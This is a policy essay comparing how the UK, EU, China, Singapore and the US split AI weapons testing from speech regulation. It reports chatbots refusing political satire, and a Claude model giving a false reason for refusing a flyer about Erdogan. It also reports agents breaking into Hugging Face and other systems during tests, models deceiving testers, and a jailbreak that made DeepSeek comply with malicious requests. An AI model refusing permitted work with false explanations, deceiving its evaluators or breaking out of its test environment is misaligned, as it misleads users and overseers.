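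Since the move, the institute has had direct access to the prime minister. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to his AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Members of Parliament have waited longer for a response. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

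One delayed meeting during a reorganisation proves little. An institute that tests for cyber-weapons can reasonably brief the prime minister before it briefs a committee, but that order would be alarming if the same institute also ruled on what people could post about the prime minister.

### Whether affected people lost a voice

Critics of the 2025 renaming worried about neglected harms and who would decide on them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him as saying it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for such harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned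 that inaction could turn the public against AI.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, made the more political complaint. He said that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train models, it risked leaving those decisions to the largest internet platforms rather than exploring them "in the democratic light of day". Neither man explicitly said that affected people had lost a voice. Rost comes closest, arguing that the renaming reduced the public's access to ways of contesting decisions.

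It is unclear how much say the public had to lose. In 2023 DSIT suggested that the institute might build tools to gather the public's views on how companies train models, help set up a way for people to report harms, and support a panel of experts from different countries and disciplines. None of these proposals gave anyone a right to an answer. A woman rejected by a biased hiring system, for example, could not appeal to the institute before or after February 2025.

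The institute had no power to take decisions away from the platforms, although Dudfield's complaint also assumes that it did. But it could have published evidence, which would have mattered to people trying to challenge a company. Lord Chris Holmes, who wants AI legislation, lists the name change and a lack of meaningful public engagement among the causes of falling public trust in his briefing *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). A government can engage the public meaningfully without changing the name back.

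### Who took up the excluded work

Kyle told Parliament that his department, which lasted only another 17 months, was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning methods of checking that a system is safe to adopt. Both could help an employer who wants to buy a fair hiring tool. Neither the letter nor the statement gives anyone the job of testing new frontier models for bias before release, which DSIT had planned in 2023.

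Ministers have also relied on existing regulators. When asked about the institute's powers in October 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the Lords, pointed to data protection, competition and equality law (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The rejected job applicant may well have a claim under equality law. To win it, she needs to know that the employer used AI and how the system treated other people, and a public testing body could have helped her find out. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff for this work, so bias and misinformation are not adequately addressed.

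The government has done much more about harmful content. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the Commons that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains powers to bring unregulated chatbots within the law. Online safety and disinformation policy now share a department and a cabinet minister, Lisa Nandy. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), mentions a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent and says he works closely with Nandy on new harms.

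So the narrowing had uneven effects. Content harms went to institutions with more legal authority than the institute ever had. Bias in frontier models went to programmes and regulators that weren't set up to test those models, and Birtwistle's question about the plan still lacks a good answer. Ball reports a wider worry that Burnham has spread AI policy so thinly across departments that nobody can grasp all of it.

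### What the public says about speech and AI

Most of the useful polling on public acceptance is American. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,005 registered voters online from 13 to 15 May 2025. Respondents had to choose between protecting free speech in politics, even if that let some deceptive content through, and stopping deceptive content, even if that limited speech the Constitution would otherwise protect. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports that 47% chose free speech and 37% chose stopping deception.

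The poll's headline figure also depends on how much concern is counted. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 81% of voters were concerned to some degree that officials could abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of politicians, but 69% were at least moderately concerned and 45% were very or extremely concerned. In the same poll, 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would. Many voters evidently want protection from AI fakes but distrust the people who would provide it.

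A later survey found the same ambivalence. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) describes a January poll of 1,000 Americans in which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating expression that people create with AI.

In Marist Poll's *The 1st Amendment in the U.S., October 2025* (2025), only 15% of Americans wanted the federal government to play a major role in deciding which speech is unacceptable, and 41% wanted it to play none. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought the Supreme Court should decide. The Court is the institution furthest from day-to-day politics, and it has to publish its reasons.

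People in other countries might accept a speech regulator more easily. FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, by the head of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes the think tank's survey of 33 countries. In every one, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content such as insults to the national flag. Everywhere except Taiwan, the most popular option was for governments and companies to regulate AI together.

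None of these surveys included a question on whether the people who test AI for weapons risks should also make decisions about speech. The results give some reason to expect Americans to distrust a combined body under a minister's control. Britons might feel differently, but nobody seems to have surveyed them on this.

Kyle's appeal to public expectations is easier to check. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then judged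 what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hinted at distraction. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Across the groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

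The result weakens one objection to a specialised institute, since a government can apparently warn people about catastrophe without making them care less about bias. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments measured the public's concern, whereas critics of the renaming worried about what officials would work on. The findings don't help Kyle much either, because people who worry most about immediate harms would still expect some body to deal with those harms, though not necessarily the institute.

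### How chatbots refuse political requests

Companies already make decisions about political speech through their models, usually without any of the procedures that people expect from a regulator. The best evidence is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the panel that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. In March 2026 the board's researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

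The researchers chose five places where the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five where they don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they named four targets, such as the head of state or the government as a whole. They asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, for yes-or-no opinions on three questions, and for two pieces of writing that justified violence or joked about it. They made each request five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, and 13,524 of these produced a usable response.

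The researchers sent everything in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user. They switched off the cloud companies' extra filters to test the models themselves. Software sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
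|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Writing about violence | 94% | 92% |

Each group of countries accounted for about 2,000 requests for flyers and limericks, so the gap amounts to about 400 additional refusals. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, which might be the training data, later tuning or deliberate restrictions, so the gap doesn't show that companies obeyed foreign governments. Taiwan protects free speech well but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, which complicates the pattern. The models also varied a great deal, and companies have since replaced several of them.

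The models' explanations are more troubling than their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, with the explanation that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it made all five flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A fair procedure requires giving a reason, and a user in Istanbul who got that answer would have received a false one.

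The board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has shaped a refusal, and to publish the government requests they receive. A testing body inside the Cabinet Office would be badly placed to enforce this, because some of the requests would come from its own government. The United States has a similar difficulty. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy in the same month as the board's study against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. If the commission adopts the policy, commissioners appointed by the president may have to judge whether an answer about the president is distorted.

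### Whether one body could meet both demands

Supporters of a combined body can reply that an institution can keep particular information secret without making all its work secret. British courts hear most cases in public, but they can hear national security evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the interests of the person excluded. Ofcom is a closer example because it regulates broadcasting and online content and also enforces security duties on telecoms companies, with technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

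The best argument for a single institution is that rules about weapons are also rules about speech. A decision about a classifier meant to stop an attack also affects thousands of lawful questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it restricted what students and researchers could learn from the model. Somebody should ask whether so broad a restriction is necessary. Evaluators who deal mainly with security agencies have little reason to ask, but free-expression lawyers in the same institution would do so out of habit.

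DSIT's 2023 design is a modest version of the same idea. An institute that makes no rules can measure models' bias, political refusals and knowledge of nerve agents, publish what is safe to publish and leave the decisions to others. This seems workable, since the Oversight Board's study needed no classified information and a government team could have run it. Such a team would need some protection if it found models unusually reluctant to criticise the British prime minister, but so would a team that found a dangerous flaw in a favoured company's model.

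The case is weaker for a body that also makes binding decisions about speech. Courts can keep secrets without losing trust mainly because judges don't answer to ministers. Ofcom has a statute and an appeals tribunal, while the AI Security Institute has neither. Publishing more wouldn't make the institute independent, because the prime minister would still control its budget and could move it to another department, as Burnham did within days of taking office. But an independent regulator can add a secure office and hire people with security clearance.

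This suggests a British government that wanted a single body should move weapons testing to Ofcom rather than bring speech rules into the Cabinet Office. The testers would lose their short route to the prime minister, and security agencies might share less with a regulator that companies can take to court. People whose posts were removed might suspect that intelligence officers had influenced the decision, and they couldn't inspect the secure office to find out. A judge with security clearance could inspect it for them and publish a yearly report on whether its staff had taken part in speech cases.

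## Authorities that already hold both jobs

Moving weapons testing to Ofcom would be new for Britain, but other governments already have authorities involved in both jobs, though to very different degrees. The European Commission enforces both the EU's content law and its rules for frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Singapore's media regulator runs AI testing programmes, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has investigated both "tech censorship" and AI safety incidents.

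| Authority | Power over content | Power over frontier models | How close the two jobs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Fines of up to 6% of turnover for large platforms | Can demand access, evaluate and restrict models, and fine up to 3% of turnover | One department, separate units and laws |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can have posts deleted and services closed | Can keep a chatbot from the public, mainly over content | One agency, which also guides a standards committee |
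| Singapore's IMDA | Can block sites and give orders to platforms | None that binds; companies test voluntarily | One agency, with a separate safety institute |
| US FTC | Enforces the 48-hour rule on intimate images; can pursue misleading claims | Can investigate broken safety promises but can't require a test | One commission, mostly using one statute |

### The European Commission

The Commission does both jobs in its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which answers to one commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. One directorate enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), and another, the AI Office, works under a different law.

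Under the DSA, the largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as risks to children or elections. The Commission checks whether a company's system for handling these risks is good enough, and seldom examines individual posts. It has supervised the largest platforms since August 2023. In December 2025 it issued its first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X for misleading users with paid "verification" badges, keeping a poor archive of its advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

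The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, it can test a model without being invited. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

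The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked providers of models with systemic risk (the EU's term for, roughly, frontier models) extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce severe risks. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

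Enforcement is further advanced on the content side, but it began three years earlier, so the difference isn't evidence of mission drift. The funding is a better reason to worry. Large platforms pay an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them under the DSA, which reserves money for content work. Testing has no equivalent fee and depends on the general EU budget. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the AI Office recover its costs from some companies that break the rules, but that can't pay for routine tests of companies that comply.

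The AI Office shares a department with a large content operation, but this didn't give it early warning that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026), reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The break-in happened weeks before the AI Office's powers began. The DSA's rules on platforms probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the agents were inside a test and nobody posted anything.

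### What the digital omnibus became

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" package to simplify its digital laws. The part on AI would centralise oversight of many AI systems, including those embedded in very large platforms, in the AI Office. Parliament adopted an amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amended text became law in July, days before the powers over frontier models began.

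The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the August 2026 date for frontier models. It was an obvious chance to delay that date too, which suggests that neither the Commission nor the member states wanted to.

The omnibus also tied the AI Office's remit to the content law. The office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large under the DSA. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include police, border and court systems. If a large social network builds an assistant on a model bought from another company, the AI Office supervises that assistant once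 the Commission designates the network for its content risks.

Legislators then added a rule about content to the AI Act. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards against such use. The ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the March 2026 negotiating position of the Council, which represents the member states. Parliament drafted an equivalent. The Grok scandal that winter probably helped. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

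The law that gives the AI Office its powers over loss of control also contains a content moderation rule, and the office shares enforcement of that rule with national authorities. The amendment that added the rule left the office's testing powers intact, but the rule was about as uncontroversial as a content rule can be. A proposal to regulate election falsehoods in the same law would have been a much harder test of whether adding content rules puts those powers at risk.

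The omnibus also restricts what information the two sides can share. According to the text annotated by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), when the AI Office investigates an AI system under its new powers, it may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. A colleague with a DSA case against the same company would need another legal way to get the same documents. The rule protects companies from speculative searches for evidence, but removes one of the main benefits people expect from a combined body. The two teams can still share methods and specialists.

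### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August, a week after the AI Office's first requests, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, these include assessing risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security.

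ChatGPT's designation as a search engine rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but most conversations don't involve a web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that it is unsettled whether the law will ever cover the chat function in its own right. They see an argument that it already does, because a company must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the designated service. If that argument fails, the content law might not cover a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT about self-harm until the chatbot searches the web.

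The DSA covers the service, including which sources it cites and how it treats young users, while the AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover the model. But the subjects overlap, most obviously in elections. OpenAI will have to assess both what its search function shows voters and whether its model can manipulate them, a risk that the EU's code of practice lists alongside weapons.

The AI Act anticipates this. Under one of its recitals, which guide how authorities read the law, authorities should presume that a company has met the matching duties in the AI Act if it has already assessed the risks of a model embedded in a designated service under the DSA. The presumption fails if significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover, such as help with culturing a virus. Somebody therefore has to check the two assessments for gaps, which is easier within one department than between two. This is the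 best argument for the EU's arrangement, although one department could also approve the same weak assessment twice. There will be no evidence either way until companies start filing these assessments for chatbots.

In January 2026, the Commission used its content law, the DSA, to open an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. The DSA was the quicker tool because the AI Office could not yet take enforcement action against the model's developer. Britain, which splits the two jobs between Ofcom and a separate institute, would have had the same option, since that option depended on having a content law that covered the service.

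### American pressure over the content law

The Commission's content work has drawn opposition from the American government. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That month the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies by letter that they might break American law if they censored Americans to comply with the DSA or Britain's Online Safety Act.

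The fine against X brought a sharper response. None of the three violations concerned which posts X should remove, but American officials, including Vice-President Vance, treated the case as censorship. The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral, the leading French AI developer, as a possible target. In late December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the DSA. The others ran organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation.

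The timetable shows no sign that the AI Office suffered after the visa bans, as it should have if political attacks spread easily within a combined body. The office's powers over frontier models began just over seven months after the bans, on the date legislators had set in 2024, and it used them within weeks. A week later the Commission designated the best-known American chatbot under the content law, so its work on content had continued too.

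The delay to the high-risk rules is harder to interpret. The necessary standards weren't ready, which is Parliament's official explanation, but American officials and companies had also lobbied against the AI Act, as had many European companies. Even if that lobbying contributed to the delay, it wouldn't show that the quarrel over speech had spread, because the lobbyists objected to the AI rules themselves.

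Pressure could still affect how firmly the Commission uses its powers, which is much harder to see than a date in a statute. A commissioner who fears tariffs might choose a friendly meeting with an American AI company over a fine. She would have the same reason for caution if the AI Office were in a different building, because a trade war would hurt the whole EU. To protect testing from this pressure, the EU would have to move enforcement from the Commission to an agency with no role in trade policy.

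### How China reviews a chatbot before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator and also an office of the Communist Party. Since August 2023, rules it issued with six other agencies have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice this covers nearly any chatbot. Officially the company only files its service, but it can't launch until the administration accepts the filing.

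The company first samples its training data for illegal material, builds a list of forbidden keywords, writes banks of test questions and records how the model answers. It sends the results to the administration's provincial office, which can query the model directly before passing the file to Beijing. A company that only builds an app on a model that has already passed goes through a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, the administration had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year.

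The tests come from a technical document published in February 2024. A national standard with much the same content replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
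| Violations of individual rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, but the full bank must have at least 2,000 questions, so the company chooses how to distribute the rest. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000.

By a count of headings, about a tenth of the list is political censorship in the narrow sense. Three of the eight risks in the first group are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information, which most foreign moderators would also look for.

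The count understates how much politics matters, because the model must also pass two refusal tests. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore has to train its model to talk about politics in an acceptable way, which is more work and more intrusive than training it to avoid the subject.

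The administration follows up after launch. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing some 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included services that hadn't filed and apps that undressed people in photographs.

### Biological and cyber risks in the Chinese rules

None of the 31 headings is about biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. The 2024 document did advise companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

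In September 2025, the standards committee that the administration guides published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, automated cyber-attacks and AI that escapes human control, and it recommends measures such as removing dangerous material from training data. But the framework is guidance with no pass mark, and companies don't have to test their models for weapons knowledge before launch. The 2026 version still covers loss of control but doesn't make it a licensing condition.

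Binding rules since then have mostly concerned content and users. Providers have had to label AI-generated material since September 2025. That December, the administration published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, covering dependence and suicide. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms. Much of the country's catastrophic risk evaluation happens outside the administration, at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published tests of models' biological and cyber abilities.

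The review's coverage is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It applies only to services for the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which people abroad download without the filters that the Chinese service runs. These limits are sensible for a speech regulator, since a model that the Chinese public can't use won't spread rumours among them, but they leave large gaps for someone worried about a stolen or escaped model.

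A US test suggests that a model can pass a compulsory review focused mainly on content and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre reported that when it used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had passed the Chinese review, and its models answered political questions in much the way Beijing would like. Multitask theory would predict this result, because a company puts its effort into the review that decides whether it can launch.

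The comparison has weaknesses, though. The centre downloaded the model and ran it without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its own service, and it was assessing a rival country's products on behalf of an administration that wanted Americans to win. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety than its American competitors, and no law required them to resist jailbreaks either. The Party also chose to emphasise content, and the same leaders would have set the budget of a separate testing body if China had one.

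China has one practical advantage, because it already has the filing system, the provincial staff and the power to refuse a launch. If its leaders decided to require biological tests before launch, they could add them to the standard and hire or borrow virologists, without creating an agency or passing a law. Neither Britain nor the United States could do that as quickly.

### Singapore's media regulator and its neighbours

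Singapore created the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in 2016 by merging its media regulator with the agency that developed its technology industry. As a result, IMDA both classifies films and promotes AI.

It can block websites, order social media services to disable access to seriously harmful material, and enforce a code of practice on online safety. In October 2024 it blocked ten websites that imitated Singaporean news sources, which the government thought foreign actors could use in a hostile influence campaign. It also houses the office that administers the law on online falsehoods. Under that law, a minister decides that a statement is false, and the office carries out the minister's instruction to have it corrected or removed. Critics have long complained that this lets the government judge claims about itself.

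IMDA has no comparable power over frontier models. Its AI work consists of testing tools, guides and voluntary trials. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can run on their own systems, and later added a toolkit for language models. In late 2024 it organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to make four language models produce biased answers about their cultures, in English and in local languages. A media regulator was a reasonable host, because judging which stereotypes are offensive in Vietnam or Indonesia requires knowledge of content moderation more than of chemistry.

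Singapore gave more technical research to a separate institution, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA and the national research fund had set up the centre with S$50 million, and the government designated it as the country's AI safety institute in 2024. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, the Singaporean institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the British one led on cyber-attacks. Singapore's part was closer to everyday harm than to catastrophe, which suits a country where scams are a major concern and there is no frontier AI developer.

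Singapore created the Online Safety Commission, with its own statute and procedure, to help individual victims of online abuse, rather than enlarging IMDA's existing operation. Victims need an answer within days, and their cases might well have crowded out IMDA's slower work on testing standards. But ministers justified the commission mainly by the needs of victims, so the decision doesn't show that they were worried about mission drift.

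IMDA's two jobs show few signs of having harmed each other. It has kept publishing AI guides through several content controversies. But its testing is voluntary and mostly doesn't cover weapons, so it rarely has to make findings that a minister or a large company would want to suppress. It has also never faced an incoming government that disliked its work on falsehoods, because the same party has governed Singapore since independence.

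### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's main consumer protection statute lets it act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Both tests are broad enough to cover a platform's speech rules and an AI company's safety promises, though the FTC never set out to do either job.

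Ferguson has used the FTC's powers most eagerly on speech. In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited people who thought platforms had silenced them to come forward. He said he was looking for market power that shows up as censorship, but FIRE thinks this was a pretext for targeting how platforms moderate. The First Amendment generally protects a private company's choice of what to publish, so Ferguson concentrates on what the company has promised. He wrote to Apple about claims that its news app left out right-leaning outlets. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports his reasoning that a company may be deceiving its customers if it presents itself as neutral while secretly blocking one side.

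The FTC was still involved in speech issues in the summer of 2026, when it was investigating YouTube over its social media policies. It hadn't accused the company of anything. Any settlement would need the approval of the FTC's two commissioners, both Republicans, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026). Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

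The FTC's work on chatbots began with children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to young users. This was content moderation in the sense of what a model may say, but the FTC also asked about the companies' tests, so it had begun to look at evaluation too.

The FTC's work moved much closer to catastrophic risk in October 2026, when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency also planned to make senior executives testify. In the incidents, unreleased models had broken into other organisations' systems or behaved deceptively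 in tests. No regulator with moderation duties had previously used compulsory powers on that subject in the United States.

This was quite a change for Ferguson. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* recounts his argument that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. The FTC later cancelled the Rytr order in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to review cases that burdened AI companies. Fifteen months after the plan, the FTC was demanding AI companies' incident records, again following the administration.

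### How far consumer protection reaches

On both speech and safety, the FTC can compare what a company told people with what the company did. If Apple says its news app is neutral, or an AI developer says it monitors its agents or tests every model for help with weapons, the FTC can check the claim with the same lawyers and the same kind of subpoena. No safety institute has this economy of scope, because an institute can measure a model but can't make a chief executive hand over emails.

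But it is a weak basis for preventing a catastrophe. A company that promises nothing is hard to accuse of deception, so an aggressive FTC may lead developers to publish vaguer safety policies. An unfairness claim doesn't depend on promises, but the FTC would have to show that injury was likely, and biological risk has no track record to use as evidence. The FTC has no virologists and runs no tests for dangerous capabilities, so it would have to rely on the companies' results, outside experts or the testing centre in the Commerce Department. It also tends to act late. By the time it sent its demands, the agents had been out of their test environments for months.

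The more serious problem is that the FTC could use its safety powers as leverage over content. If a company is waiting to hear whether the agency will sue over a safety incident, and the agency's chair writes to complain that its chatbot is unfair to conservatives, the company might change the chatbot without any order, and nobody outside would know why. There is no evidence that this has happened with Anthropic or OpenAI. But *Censorship-by-Proxy* (Sperry, 2026) argues that the administration took office promising to end government pressure on speech and then redirected that pressure through the FTC and the broadcasting regulator. A company that accepts this argument has reason to read every letter from the FTC as political, even a sensible one about safeguards.

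Ferguson's second role increases the concern. In October 2026 Trump chose him and the director of national intelligence to head the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force soon announced that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but Ferguson has some through the FTC, which makes the announcement harder to ignore.

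With any authority that holds both jobs, there is a danger that it will use its power in one to get its way in the other, and the Commission and the Chinese administration have stronger powers than the FTC. A Chinese developer that wants its next model approved won't dispute a decision about a post. The Commission at least has to publish its decisions and defend them before the EU's Court of Justice when companies challenge them, as they often do. Combining the powers is tolerable to the extent that outsiders can check whether the authority is misusing them in this way.

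### What four such different systems can show

These authorities are a poor basis for predicting what would happen to a combined body in, say, Britain or Canada. Two of them have never been through a change of ruling party, so their survival is no evidence that speech work is politically safe. The FTC's priorities changed with the presidency, but it did little testing that the change could have harmed. Only the Commission has strong legal powers over both content and frontier models in a system with contested elections and independent courts, and it has had its powers over models for only four months.

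In China, the same agency has a detailed exam for content moderation and little more than guidance for catastrophic risk evaluation. I doubt that combining the jobs explains much of this difference, even though China looks like the best example of moderation displacing catastrophic risk evaluation. With two agencies and the same leaders, the result would probably be similar, because the Party cares about political stability and would fund the agencies accordingly. The Chinese case does show that the power to stop a launch doesn't lead an authority to test for the worst risks, so the rules have to require those tests.

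All four have kept caseworkers and testers apart, though their governments agree on very little about speech. The Commission has separate directorates, Singapore put its institute in a university, Chinese laboratories do much of the serious risk testing, and the American testers work in another department. This separation is partly an accident of history, because the content regulators existed first and the engineers were elsewhere. But none of the four has tried to make one team do both jobs, which suggests that the practical choice is how much management, law and information separate teams should share.

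The Commission is the authority most worth watching. Since 2 December, its AI Office has had to enforce a ban on sexual deepfakes while also running an evaluation unit that started with 36 people. Victims will file complaints, and journalists will count them. The fear of mission drift will look exaggerated if the evaluation unit grows while the complaints come in, but if its engineers spend 2027 testing nudification apps, critics of combined bodies will have the modern example they have lacked so far.

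## Arrangements between full merger and full separation

The European Commission already has an intermediate arrangement, with separate directorates and laws under one commissioner. Governments could also give one agency two protected budgets, require two agencies to share information, set up a laboratory that tests models for several regulators, or leave testing to an industry-funded standards body.

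An invented case helps to compare these arrangements. A company plans to release a model in three weeks, and a national election is eight weeks away. In tests, the model writes malware that gets into seven of ten simulated hospital networks. In a trial, a conversation with the model moves volunteers' ratings of a political party by 12 points out of 100, compared with 4 for the previous model. The two abilities are more dangerous together because many break-ins begin when an attacker persuades an employee to open a file or give up a password, and this model could both write the malware and persuade the employee.

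In Britain today, the AI Security Institute would probably learn of the malware before any other public body, provided the company gave it the model. It could warn the National Cyber Security Centre within hours but couldn't delay the release. Nobody would have to tell Ofcom, which hasn't shared a minister with the institute since July 2026. Even if told, Ofcom could do little with the persuasion result, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers illegal content and harm to children, and it is legal to persuade an adult to vote a certain way.

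### One agency with two protected budgets

Under this design, Parliament would create one agency with a head of content and a head of testing. Each would have a fixed term and a budget that the chief executive couldn't change, so nobody could reassign the testers to content work during a scandal over images. The two heads would still share lawyers, buildings and a chief executive who could settle their disputes.

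The Bank of England partly separates setting interest rates from supervising banks and insurers, giving each job to a different committee. The governor chairs both committees, but the supervisors have their own chief executive, and fees from the firms they supervise cover the cost of supervision.

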